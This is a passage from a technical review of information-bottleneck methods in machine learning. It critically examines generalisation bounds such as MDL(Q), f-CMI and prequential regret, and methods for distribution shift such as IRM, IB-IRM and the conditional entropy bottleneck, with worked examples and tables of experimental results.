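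With MDL(Q)/n at 0.01 and 50,000 examples in ten equally common classes, the earlier bound is about 0.14 (0.28 with the extra factor) and the leading term of the new one is 0.01. Sefidgaran and colleagues call r negligible, and their plot for a training error of 0.05 supports this. r matters more at zero training error, where the full inequality allows a gap of roughly 0.04, which is still much better than 0.14. It allows a gap of nearly 0.02 even if MDL(Q) is zero. For the memorising encoder, the inequality allows a test error of about 0.7, and the true error is 0.5.

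Both bounds depend only on the encoder and hold for any decoder. The 2025 paper also has a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ and depends on δ only through a logarithm. By contrast, Xu and Raginsky's high-probability bound divides the information by δ.

### Geometric compression

Mutual information doesn't change if you rename the codes one-to-one. A layer whose codes form ten tight clusters can therefore have the same I(X;Z) as one whose codes are scattered, as long as distinct inputs keep distinct codes. Sefidgaran and colleagues cite experiments in which generalisation depends on this clustering, called geometric compression, rather than on I(X;Z).

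Their "lossy" bounds take clustering into account. They use the description length of a rounded version of the trained encoder, for instance one that moves each code to the centre of its cluster. If there is one cluster per class, the labels determine the rounded codes, so the description length is zero. For the exact codes of a deterministic network with continuous outputs, it would be infinite. Rounding adds a term ε to the bound, which is the largest amount by which rounding may change the average generalisation gap. This is milder than the corresponding term for binned activations in the previous section, which depends on the worst possible input. However, ε is a difference between two generalisation gaps, so checking it requires knowing how rounding affects the loss on new inputs.

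### The Gaussian-mixture penalty

VIB compares every code with one fixed Gaussian. Sefidgaran and colleagues give each class its own mixture of Gaussians and fit the mixtures while the network trains. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each input, as in VIB. For each batch of training examples, the method then

1. works out how much each Gaussian in the mixture for the example's class contributes to its code, with weights similar to those in the attention mechanism of a transformer;
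2. moves the Gaussians part of the way towards the codes they account for, and adds a little noise so that the mixture depends less on the particular examples;
3. penalises codes that the mixture describes badly.

The penalty is

−Σᵢ log Σₘ α(yᵢ,m) exp(−KL(P(z|xᵢ) ‖ Q(yᵢ,m)))

where Q(y,m) is the m-th Gaussian for class y and α(y,m) is its weight. The experiments used a lossy version of this penalty. They compared it with VIB and with category-dependent VIB, the method from the 2024 paper, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), INTEL (photographs of scenes) and USPS (handwritten digits). The table shows the average test accuracy over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.

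| Encoder and dataset | No penalty | VIB | Category-dependent VIB | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Four-layer network, USPS | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Four-layer network, INTEL | 75.6% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

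The mixture is best in every row, by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points over the next method. But the baseline accuracy is low. A ResNet18 trained in the ordinary way with augmented images reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10, so these results don't show how much the penalty would improve a well-tuned network.

They also don't test the bound, because Sefidgaran and colleagues penalise only the part of MDL(Q) that concerns the training set. The rest depends on the codes of the ghost inputs, which nobody has during training. On the training set, the memorising encoder's codes are identical to the labels, so its penalty can be as low as that of an encoder that is right on every input. The extra 50,000 bits appear only when the ghost codes are included. *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring* (2025) extends the bounds to several encoders and to numerical targets.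 It presents it as an advantage that each training batch gives a usable estimate of the codes' complexity, but that estimate also leaves out the ghost codes.

A developer could set aside real examples as a ghost sample and calculate the description length after training. But if those examples have labels, measuring the error on them is simpler. Sefidgaran and colleagues plot their bound for CIFAR-10 against a range of possible values of MDL(Q)/n. The plot shows how small MDL(Q)/n would have to be for a given bound, but not its actual value for a trained network.

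### Counting only what the decoder can use

Mutual information credits a code with everything that the best imaginable decoder could extract from it. A real decoder may be a single linear layer. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, therefore define both sufficiency and minimality relative to a family V of decoders, such as all networks of a given size. The usable information about the label is

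I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − (lowest expected log loss of any decoder in V)

and a code is V-sufficient if this is as high as possible. For minimality, take all the inputs of one class, give them arbitrary new labels, and ask how well a decoder in V can predict those labels from the code. A V-minimal code makes this no easier than guessing. In the three-bit example, the inputs 000, 001, 010 and 011 all belong to the class 0. The full copy lets a decoder tell them apart, so it could learn any labelling of them. The first-bit code gives all four the same value, and a decoder has nothing to work with.

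If the label is a function of the input and the code is exactly V-minimal and V-sufficient, then every decoder in V that fits the training data as well as possible also has the best achievable test loss. This is because no decoder in V can treat a training example differently from a new example of the same class. The result is strong, but it requires minimality and sufficiency on the true distribution. The memorising encoder satisfies both perfectly on the training set, but it is far from V-sufficient on the true distribution, where its code is almost always 0. Dubois and colleagues prove the result only for exact minimality and leave open whether a bound exists for nearly minimal codes.

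They do prove that the objective can be estimated from M training examples, with an error of at most

2R + β log C + B √(2 ln(1/δ) / M)

where R measures the complexity of the family V, C is the number of classes, B is the maximum loss, and β is the weight of the minimality term. The middle part does not shrink as data are added. Since log C is also the most that the minimality information can be, a margin of β log C allows any value of that term at all. Nor does the formula have a term for how much the encoder depends on the training set.

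In practice, the method attaches several extra decoders to the encoder. Each tries to learn a random labelling within a class, and training adjusts the encoder so that they fail. To test it, Dubois and colleagues froze the encoder and searched for the worst decoder they could find, one that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images but did as badly as possible on the test images. The resulting log losses were:

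| Encoder trained with | Worst decoder | Average decoder |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| VIB | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Assigning each of the ten classes equal probability gives a loss of 2.30, so the unregularised encoder allowed decoders that were much worse than guessing. With the decodable bottleneck, the choice of decoder made almost no difference, as the theory suggests. This is good evidence for someone who publishes an encoder for others to build on. However, when the whole network was trained in the ordinary way, the method did slightly worse than dropout.

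Dubois and colleagues also measured V-minimality in 562 convolutional networks that differed in depth, width, dropout, batch size, weight decay, learning rate and the size of Z. All the networks had reached a training loss of 0.01, which removes a weakness of the 540-network study in the previous section, where training loss alone predicted the gap about as well as the information did. Kendall's rank correlation between V-minimality and the gap was 0.47 for accuracy and 0.50 for log loss. A correlation of 0.47 means that the measure correctly ranks two randomly chosen networks about 74% of the time. The best competing predictor for accuracy, a measure of how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights, had a correlation of 0.39 on these networks but 0.48 in an earlier study of similar ones. V-minimality is therefore about as good as the best known predictors, and calculating it requires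 only the training set and one layer's codes.

### Estimating information in the weights from gradients

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, use the penalty on I(w;S), the information in the weights, that Achille and Soatto had already derived both from the information bottleneck and from a PAC-Bayes bound. The guarantee that Wang and colleagues cite is Xu and Raginsky's limit on the average gap. Their contribution is a cheap way to estimate I(w;S) during training. They assume that the weights follow Gaussian distributions whose covariances are proportional before and after seeing the data, and arrive at

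Ĩ = (n/T) Σₜ [Δw · gₜ]²

where Δw is the change in the weights from a pretrained starting point and gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the t-th of T batches. The estimate is large if the weights have moved far in directions that affect the loss.

With this estimate, networks with linear, tanh, ReLU and sigmoid activations all show a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. The binned I(X;Z) had reliably shown this pattern only for saturating functions such as tanh. Part of the fall in the new estimate may simply reflect shrinking gradients. As a network comes to predict every training label with near certainty, its gradients shrink towards zero and so does the estimate, even if the labels are random and the network has memorised them.

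The derivation also drops constants, so under the Gaussian assumptions Ĩ is only proportional to the information. It can rank networks, but a developer cannot put it into Xu and Raginsky's formula to get a limit on the gap.

### Recognising training inputs

It takes much less information to recognise a photograph than to redraw it. Lyu, Liu and colleagues, in *Recognizable Information Bottleneck*, build on bounds that use this difference. Pair each training example with a ghost example, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training set. After training, someone sees both codes in every pair and tries to work out the tosses. If U stands for the tosses, the f-CMI bound (for functional conditional mutual information) is

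average gap ≤ √((2/n) I(Z;U | pairs))

with the information in nats. Each toss has only 1 bit of entropy, so the information can't exceed n bits even for a deterministic network, whereas I(S;W) can be infinite. The bound drops below 1 when the codes reveal less than 0.72 bits per pair, and a limit of 0.1 requires less than a hundredth of a bit per pair.

The memorising encoder reveals the toss whenever at least one example in the pair has the label 1, because such an example has the code 1 if it was in the training set and 0 otherwise. Three in four pairs contain such an example, which gives 0.75 bits per pair and a limit of about 1.02. The bound is vacuous for this encoder, as it should be for a model that only guesses on new inputs.

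Estimating the information takes many training runs, so Lyu and colleagues replace it with recognizability. They train a second network, the critic, to tell which of two codes came from the training set. The critic's ROC curve plots its rate of correct detections against its rate of false alarms, and recognizability is twice the area under that curve, minus 1. It is 0 if the critic can only guess and 1 if the critic is always right. During training, a penalty pushes the encoder towards codes that the critic can't tell apart.

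The theorem behind this replacement is weak. It bounds recognizability above by I(Z;U | pairs) plus a constant (0.72 if the information is in bits). So low information implies low recognizability, but a guarantee would need low recognizability to imply low information. Recognizability also never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if the codes of all n pairs together reveal less than 0.28 bits.

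The experimental results are better. Lyu and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST, with 25 runs per setting. Their method had the lowest test error in all nine combinations of dataset and training-set size. Three of the combinations were:

| Test error | No penalty | VIB | PAC-Bayes bottleneck | Recognizable bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
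| CIFAR-10, 1,250 examples | 61.5% | 59.8% | 61.2% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 examples | 32.8% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 31.1% |
| SVHN, 1,250 examples | 30.0% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 27.7% |

The recognizable bottleneck had an advantage because it used a validation set as its ghost sample, while the other methods used only the training set. The method doesn't need labels for these extra examples, so they may be easy to obtain. But their inputs have to resemble the training data. With 20,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and SVHN images as ghosts, the error was 37.1%, compared with 32.8% without any penalty.

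Lyu and colleagues also plotted the f-CMI bound for trained networks, which was below 1 on all three datasets. Recognizability followed the generalisation gap closely but sometimes underestimated it on SVHN. They acknowledge that this can happen because recognizability is an approximation, not an upper bound. Using the f-CMI bound after training with the recognizability penalty requires a new ghost sample, because the bound assumes that training never used the ghost examples and the penalty uses them at every step.

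### The cost of learning labels in order

Yang and colleagues measure compression from the training process itself. Their measure, prequential regret, is based on a scheme for transmitting labels. A sender and a receiver both have the inputs, the untrained network and the training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, encoding each block with the network trained on the earlier ones. The receiver decodes each block and trains on it in exactly the same way, so it can decode the next. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gives that label.

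Suppose there are 800 examples with ten classes, sent in four blocks:

| Block | Examples | Encoded with | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Equal probabilities | 3.32 | 332 |
| 2 | 100 | Network trained on block 1 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 3 | 200 | Network trained on blocks 1–2 | 2.0 | 400 |
| 4 | 400 | Network trained on blocks 1–3 | 1.5 | 600 |

The whole message takes 1,582 bits. The final network, trained on all 800 examples, could encode the same labels at 0.1 bits each, or 80 bits. The regret is the difference, 1,502 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly defines regret for any code as the extra bits it needs compared with the best model in hindsight.

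At the end the receiver has both the labels and the trained network, although no one sent its weights. The message must therefore contain a description of the network, and the regret is a natural guess at the length of that description. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly takes the model's description length to be the area between the curve of code lengths and the final loss.

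Yang and colleagues make the guess precise under a condition that applies to networks that nearly interpolate, or fit almost every training label. With θ for the trained weights, the condition is

Q(labels | inputs, θ) ≥ T(labels | inputs, θ)

Q is the probability that the trained network assigns to the training labels. T is the probability that someone would assign to those labels if they inferred them from the inputs, the final weights and the training procedure. The proof has three steps.

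1. The regret is the logarithm of the final network's probability for the labels divided by the probability that the block-by-block code gave them.
2. The condition allows T to replace Q in that ratio. Bayes' rule then turns the result into the description length of the weights, plus a term comparing the true label distribution with the block-by-block code.
3. The added term is never negative on average, because no code beats the true distribution on average.

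For deterministic training, the expected regret is therefore at least H(θ | inputs), the entropy of the weights given the training inputs.

The condition is hard to meet. In the four-block example Q is 2^−80, so someone trying to infer the labels from the weights must be left with at least 80 bits of uncertainty. But in a network with 32-bit weights, changing one label will nearly always change at least one digit of the weights, so someone could in principle recover the labels exactly. T is then 1 and the condition fails, unless the weights are rounded coarsely or have noise added. Yang and colleagues note that the condition fails under strong memorisation and that nobody can verify it directly for a deep network.

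The proof then connects regret to the encoder-complexity term, which is at most H(θ). But the theorem bounds only H(θ | inputs), which is smaller than H(θ) by the information the weights contain about the training inputs. If each input has one correct label and training is deterministic, the inputs determine the labels and therefore the weights, so H(θ | inputs) is zero even though the encoder may contain millions of bits about the training images. The proof therefore does not show that low regret implies a low encoder-complexity term.

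### Why the regret bound is always vacuous

The bound on test error has a more serious problem. It covers m training examples and a fixed test set of n examples, and uses a description that specifies the weights and which of the m + n examples were in the training set. For 15,000 training images and 10,000 test images, specifying the split takes about 24,000 bits, which is more than the 10,000 needed to record whether the network is right or wrong on every test image.

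One can check the consequence in the formula. The theorem rules out a number of test errors only if the chance of a random split producing it is below

(δ/2) × 2^(−2 E[regret]/δ) / (number of possible splits)

If a network makes no training errors but is wrong on every test example, exactly one split puts all the mistakes in the test set, so the chance is 1 divided by the number of possible splits. That is above the threshold even if the regret is zero, and training errors only raise the chance. The bound therefore never rules out a test error of 100%, for any network or dataset, and neither does the version for randomised training.

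### What the regret correlations measure

Regret is nevertheless the best predictor of the gap among the measures in this section. Yang and colleagues repeated the design of the 540-network study on CIFAR-10, with 40 blocks of growing size. Regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap for both loss and classification error. The sum of I(X;Z|Y) and the encoder term had reached only 0.72 for classification error. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, the correlations for regret were again above 0.9. Three of those networks had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length. All three had fitted less than a quarter of their training labels.

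Much of this correlation follows from the definition. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's test loss from the message length where regret subtracts its training loss. Combining the two definitions gives

regret / n = gap in loss + (excess description length) / n

If the final network in the four-block example has a test loss of 1.3 bits, the gap is 1.2 bits and the excess description length is 542 bits, or 0.68 per example. Regret is the sum of the two, 1.88 bits per example. Because regret includes the gap, a high correlation between them is much less surprising than it would be for a measure of the weights alone. The correlation isn't automatically perfect, because the excess description length also varies between networks.

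Regret can include the generalisation gap without a separate test set because each block is new to the network that encodes it. In the experiments, the last block held about an eighth of the training data. Its code length is an ordinary validation loss for a network trained on the other seven eighths, and subtracting the final training loss from it gives a direct estimate of the gap, without the other 39 blocks. The memorising model has a high regret because it can't predict the labels in any new block. The message therefore takes at least 1 bit per label, or 50,000 bits in all, while the final network encodes the same labels in almost no bits.

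### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Data needed | Was a non-vacuous value reported? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL(Q) | Training set and a ghost sample of the same size; the penalty uses only the training set | Only for assumed values of MDL(Q)/n | Q is symmetric; for the fast rate, training error is near zero |
| Decodable bottleneck | Training set | No; the theorem covers only the ideal case | Exact V-minimality on the true distribution; the input determines the label |
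| PAC-Bayes bottleneck | Training set for the estimate; many training sets for I(w;S) itself | No; the estimate is only proportional to the information | Gaussian weights |
| Recognizable bottleneck | Training set and ghost inputs; repeated runs for the f-CMI bound | Yes for the f-CMI bound; recognizability is not a bound | Training has not used the ghost sample |
| Prequential regret | Training set, with up to 40 rounds of training | No; the bound always allows 100% error | Near-interpolation; weights with finite precision |

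All five also assume that new examples are independent draws from the training distribution. For MDL(Q) and the f-CMI bound, this assumption makes it a matter of chance which examples are used for training and which are ghosts. The encoder that keeps only the second input bit, which always equals the target in training but not in deployment, therefore passes these tests too. MDL(Q) is zero, the code is exactly V-minimal and V-sufficient, and nobody can tell training codes from ghost codes.

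## Checking the claim when the data distribution changes

Every bound so far covers new examples from the training distribution. Deployment data often come from a different distribution even though the task is the same, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. A bottleneck objective computed on training data contains no information about such a change, and compression can make a model rely more on a feature that no longer predicts the label in deployment.

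### Colour and shape

Suppose a model must sort objects into two equally common classes using two clues, colour and shape, each with two possible values. In training, colour matches the label 90% of the time and shape 75%, and the clues are independent given the label. Colour then carries 0.531 bits about the label and shape 0.189. In deployment, shape still matches 75% of the time, but colour matches only 10%.

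| Code | I(X;Z) in training | I(Z;Y) in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 1.881 | 0.601 | 90% | 10% |
| Colour | 1 | 0.531 | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 1 | 0.189 | 75% | 75% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

A bottleneck that can hold only one clue keeps colour. Shape also takes one bit but carries less information about the label, so it scores worse than colour on the objective at every β. Colour is the best of these four codes for β between about 1.9 and 12.6.

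The uncompressed code also fails in deployment. When the clues disagree in training, colour is right three times out of four, so a decoder that receives both follows colour. Compression neither created nor prevented this shortcut, but it did remove the clue that stayed reliable.

In deployment, the colour code still has 0.531 bits of mutual information with the label, because mutual information does not depend on which code stands for which label. The trained decoder relies on the pairing it learned in training, so it is right only 10% of the time. Someone who monitored only I(Z;Y) would see it fall to zero if colour matched the label half the time, then rise again as the model became worse than guessing.

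The decoder's log-probabilities do reveal the reversal, but calculating the loss requires labelled examples from deployment. The average loss there is 3.0 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing, so the lower bound on I(Z;Y) is −2.0 bits.

### Density ratios

Suppose the correct label for each input is the same in training and deployment, and only the frequencies of the inputs change. If no set of inputs is more than ρ times as common in deployment as in training, then

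deployment error ≤ ρ × error on the training distribution

The bound holds because the inputs that the model gets wrong can become at most ρ times as common in deployment. If the error is 1% on the training distribution and ρ is 50, the bound allows a deployment error of 50%. To guarantee at most 1% in deployment, the model would need an error of at most 0.02% on the training distribution.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this to calculate how many training examples are required. For a model that fits its training data perfectly, a ratio of 50 multiplies that number by slightly more than 50. Their version covers only sets of inputs whose probability in deployment is at least the target error, so a few very unusual inputs don't invalidate the guarantee.

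The ratio of deployment probability to training probability grows quickly with the number of features. If an input has 100 independent features, and one value of each becomes 1.1 times as common, the input that combines all of those values becomes about 13,800 times as common. An error rate of one in 10,000 on the training distribution then gives a vacuous bound on deployment error, since the bound is above 1.

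The colour example shows why the probability of each label for a given input must stay the same. Colour and shape disagree on 30% of inputs in training and 70% in deployment, so the ratio is 2.3. Multiplying the training error of 10% by this ratio gives a limit of 23%, but the deployment error is 90%. The formula fails because the label probabilities have changed. Comparing how common each combination of input and label is in training and deployment gives a ratio of 9 and a correct limit of 90%. A developer would need labelled deployment data to estimate that ratio, and could use the same data to measure the error directly.

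### Inputs that training could never produce

Aaronson and colleagues describe a network that distinguishes cats from dogs in photographs. The top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image but is yellow in deployment. This makes the ratio infinite, so the bound provides no guarantee, although few people would expect the network to fail.

The network could in principle have learned a rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel is yellow. That rule fits the training data perfectly and gets every new image wrong. Aaronson and colleagues compare this to a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Every emerald seen so far fits both the claim that emeralds are green and the claim that they are green until some future date and blue afterwards.

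Their answer is to prefer sparse rules, which use few features. Suppose the true rule uses at most k of n features and the learner considers only rules of that kind. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules on k features, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. With high probability, every such rule that fits the training data has an error of at most ε once the number of examples is roughly

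(d + k log n) / ε

up to constants and further logarithms. This limit on the error holds in any deployment distribution that matches training on the features used by the learned rule and the true rule together. All other features may change in any way, so the yellow pixel is harmless if neither rule uses it. Searching among many features is cheap: going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the log n term.

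The condition covers both the true rule and the learned rule because covering only one is not enough. If the true rule is "copy the first bit" and the second bit is always 0 in training, the rule "1 if the two bits differ" also fits the training data. That learned rule is always wrong once the second bit is always 1, even if the first bit's distribution hasn't changed. A developer can check the features that the learned rule uses, but usually doesn't know which features the true rule uses.

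Sparsity penalises the number of features used and the bottleneck penalises the number of bits, but neither removes a shortcut that consists of a single feature. The earlier encoder that keeps only the second bit uses one feature and one bit. The theorem gives no guarantee for it because the relation between the two bits changes in deployment. Aaronson and colleagues also give a bound for cases where no rule fits perfectly. For the colour rule in the example above, that bound is 1.4, which is vacuous, as it should be.

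An image classifier usually depends on every pixel to some extent, so the features it uses may include the whole image. The paper therefore extends the results to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of the inputs. Training and deployment data then need to match only on those combinations, but the number of examples required can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

### Restricting the encoder to a causal neighbourhood

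Someone who knows how the data arise can choose in advance which inputs the encoder receives. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) restricts the encoder to the target's Markov blanket, meaning its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these variables are known, no other variable adds information about the target.

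The guarantee assumes that the distribution of the target given its blanket is the same in training and deployment. Under squared loss, a predictor's excess error (how much its error exceeds that of the best possible predictor) is then at most ρ times as large in deployment as in training, where ρ depends only on the distributions of the blanket variables in the two settings. Variables outside the blanket can change arbitrarily.

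Elsewhere, the paper states that the two excess errors are equal, but this is true in general only if the blanket variables have the same distribution in both settings. The ratio can also be unbounded, even for ordinary changes. If two normal distributions have the same spread but different means, the ratio of the second's density to the first's grows without limit in one tail.

Javidian illustrates the method by predicting a numerical target that depends on a few stable causes. Many other variables are proxies for the same causes, and their relation to the causes changes sign in deployment. The linear method reached an R² of 0.82 in deployment when restricted to the blanket, and −15.89 when given every variable. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

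Javidian attributes this failure to a tight bottleneck's tendency to retain the proxies. But a theorem in the paper implies that the ideal linear bottleneck would not use them, because they add no information about the target beyond what the causes provide. The failure must therefore come from estimating the solution from a finite sample, or from how the program calculated it. For variables that are not Gaussian, the paper shows only that at least one optimal encoder uses the blanket alone. Other encoders may tie with it, as the second-bit encoder did with the first-bit encoder.

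The bottleneck contributes little to the linear results. For a single numerical target, the method reduces to ordinary linear regression on the blanket variables, so the protection against a change in distribution comes from the choice of inputs. In a test on signalling proteins in human immune cells, Javidian trained on 853 cells under one chemical stimulus and predicted the levels of ten proteins in 913 cells under another. The linear method had a higher R² than an ordinary neural network for nine of the ten. For five of them, its R² was the same as that of a standard Gaussian network model without a bottleneck. A variational bottleneck restricted to the blanket did reasonably well on most proteins but had an R² of −4.67 on one, where the linear method had 0.46.

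The Markov blanket would not help with colour and shape. Colour carries information about the label beyond what shape carries, so it belongs to the blanket, and the distribution of the label given the blanket changes in deployment. Javidian suggests using only the label's direct causes when its effects are unstable. This would remove colour if colour is an effect of the label, but it requires knowing that beforehand.

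### Training in several environments

Data from several training environments can show which relations are stable. Suppose a second environment of the same size is added, in which colour matches the label 80% of the time and shape again matches it 75% of the time. Only the relation between colour and label differs between the two environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this difference by searching for a code for which the same decoder is optimal in every training environment.

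Whether colour passes the test depends on the loss. With the error rate as the loss, "copy the colour" is the best decoder for the colour code in both environments, so colour passes. With log loss, the best decoder gives the label matching the colour a probability of 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, so colour fails and shape passes. The developer must then use shape, which raises the training error from 15% to 25%.

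*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves when a bottleneck improves invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The combined objective, IB-IRM, chooses the predictor with the lowest output entropy among those that are accurate and pass the invariance test. For a network without noise, minimising this entropy is the same as minimising I(X;Z).

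Now suppose that shape alone determines the label and colour is an unreliable copy of shape. A classifier that gives shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1 makes no errors in any training environment, so it passes the invariance test. If deployment contains colours more extreme than any in training, the colour term can outweigh the shape term. If colour matches shape 90% of the time, a code with both clues has 1.47 bits of entropy, while shape alone has 1 bit. Colour alone also has 1 bit but leads to errors. The bottleneck objective therefore selects shape.

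The general theorem for classification covers linear models and requires the following:

- A fixed linear boundary in the invariant features (the ones with a stable relation to the label) determines the label, apart from random flips at a fixed rate below one half.
- The invariant features are bounded and never lie on the boundary, and every value they take in deployment also occurred in training.
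- In training, the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded random noise.

Under these conditions, both IB-IRM and the bottleneck without the invariance test reach the lowest possible error in every allowed environment, while ordinary training and IRM fail. The result applies to the exact objective and the true training distributions, so it does not establish how many examples are enough.

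The second condition matters. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the training classes are separated by a gap and the deployment data may contain new values of the invariant features, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest error. This is because at least two boundaries fit the training data equally well but classify some of the new values differently.

When the spurious features carry extra information about the target, the bottleneck alone fails. In this case, IRM and IB-IRM both succeed at linear regression if there are more than twice as many training environments as input dimensions and the differences between environments meet a mild condition. IB-IRM therefore has a guarantee whether or not the spurious features carry extra information, which gives a developer who doesn't know which case applies some reason to choose it.

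The third condition requires the spurious features to have more entropy than the invariant ones. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) shows how IB-IRM can fail without it. In the paper's first example, the label is the sign of the invariant feature, which is −3 or −1 in one training environment and 1 or 3 in the other. The spurious feature is always −2 in the first environment and 2 in the second. It predicts every training label and has zero entropy within each environment, so IB-IRM selects it. In deployment, the spurious feature is always 1 and the invariant feature is −1 or 3, both of which occurred in training, and the selected classifier is wrong half the time.

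In Deng and Jia's second example, the invariant feature has six equally common values (2.58 bits of entropy) and the spurious feature has two (1 bit). IB-IRM again selects the spurious feature, whose relation to the label reverses in deployment, so every prediction is wrong. Deng and Jia propose a method that avoids both failures, but it needs someone to supply the label an object would have if some of its features were different.

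Ahuja and colleagues also tested their methods on images. They used two sets of coloured digits. In one set, colour carries information about the label beyond the digit itself, as in the colour-and-shape example, but in the other it doesn't. They also used Terra Incognita, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and COCO, which contains photographs of everyday objects.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | Invariance only (IRM) | Both (IB-IRM) |
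|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour adds information | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Coloured digits, colour adds none | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the two digit datasets match the theory well. The task in the first row has two classes, so the bottleneck alone only brought the model back to chance accuracy. On the photographs, the bottleneck alone did best, and adding the invariance penalty reduced performance. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this result on COCO to imperfect tuning.

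The trained versions only approximate the objectives in the theorem. They penalise the variance of the output instead of its entropy and replace the invariance test with a penalty on gradients. On a synthetic cow-and-camel task in which the animal features determine the label, IB-IRM had an error of 0% with three training environments and 43% with six. The bottleneck alone had an error of 2% with six.

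### Matching the penalty to the shift

Which penalty helps depends on why the training data differ from the deployment data. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, represent this difference with a variable t, which records whether an example was selected for training or comes from deployment. They split the total shift into two parts:

I(X,Y;t) = I(X;t) + I(Y;t|X)

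The first part is the change in the inputs, and the second is the change in the relation between inputs and labels. A model that fits the training distribution perfectly must make errors in deployment whenever the second part is above zero. For an encoder, the quantity corresponding to the second part is I(Y;t|Z), the change in the relation between codes and labels.

In the colour-and-shape example, with equal amounts of training and deployment data, the shift I(Y;t|Z) is 0.412 bits when Z is the full input, 0.531 when Z is colour and zero when Z is shape. Removing the shift therefore requires discarding colour, which was useful in training. But a bottleneck that discards shape and keeps colour makes the shift larger. Federici and colleagues write that the bottleneck penalty "blindly discards data-features" because it uses no information about environments.

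They compare it with three penalties that do use a record E of each example's environment. They call one of these "sufficiency", but it concerns stability across environments, unlike the sufficiency discussed so far.

| Penalty | What it asks of the code | When it limits I(Y;t\|Z) |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), bottleneck | Little information about the input | No general result |
| I(E;Z), independence | The same distribution of codes in every environment | No general result; it can increase the shift |
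| I(Y;E\|Z), "sufficiency" | The same relation between code and label in every environment | Selection for training depends only on the environment |
| I(E;Z\|Y), separation | The same distribution of codes within each class | Selection depends on environment and label, with an added term for changed class frequencies |

The last two require that a penalty that is zero on the training data also be zero on the training and deployment data combined. More training environments make this more plausible but can't prove it. None of the results covers codes that never occurred in training.

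Federici and colleagues tested the penalties on three versions of the coloured digits. In the standard version, the sufficiency and separation penalties both reduced the deployment error. When the environment also changed how common each digit was, only the sufficiency penalty reduced it. When the environment changed how common each label was, only the separation penalty reduced the error from a changed relation without discarding all the information in the picture.

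These results come from optimising each penalty directly, which was possible because colour and digit have few values. Neural networks trained with the usual approximations often did worse. IRM, which approximates "sufficiency", ended far from the best solution on the second version. The architecture of VIB models influenced whether they lost colour, digit or drawing style first. A developer who knows how the data were selected can therefore choose a suitable penalty, but still has to test the trained model.

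### Robustness experiments

Without a theorem for the shift at hand, the remaining support is experimental. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed that models fail on altered or unfamiliar inputs partly because they retain too much information about their training data. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) minimises

I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y)

The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) objective is the ordinary bottleneck with β = γ + 1. In practice, CEB differs from the variational information bottleneck (VIB) in its approximation, which compares each code with a learned distribution for its class, while VIB uses one distribution for all classes. Fischer presents the link to robustness as a hypothesis to test, not a theorem.

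Fischer trained large networks on CIFAR-10 and also tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 newer images that other researchers collected to resemble the original test set. The network with strong compression scored 97.5% on the original test set and 93.6% on the new one, while the network with weak compression scored 97.1% and 91.9%. Stronger compression reduced the drop from 5.2 to 3.9 percentage points. But the difference on the new set is only about 34 images, and Fischer had picked the most accurate of three networks at each compression setting, based on the original test set. A published network without a bottleneck was more accurate than either network on both test sets.

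On Fashion-MNIST, more compression made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to the images. CEB and VIB networks with moderate or strong compression also never memorised random labels, whereas ordinary networks always did. On CIFAR-10, the strongly compressed network resisted most of the attacks better than a network trained specifically to withstand them. Each attack took only seven steps, so attacks with more steps might have succeeded more often.

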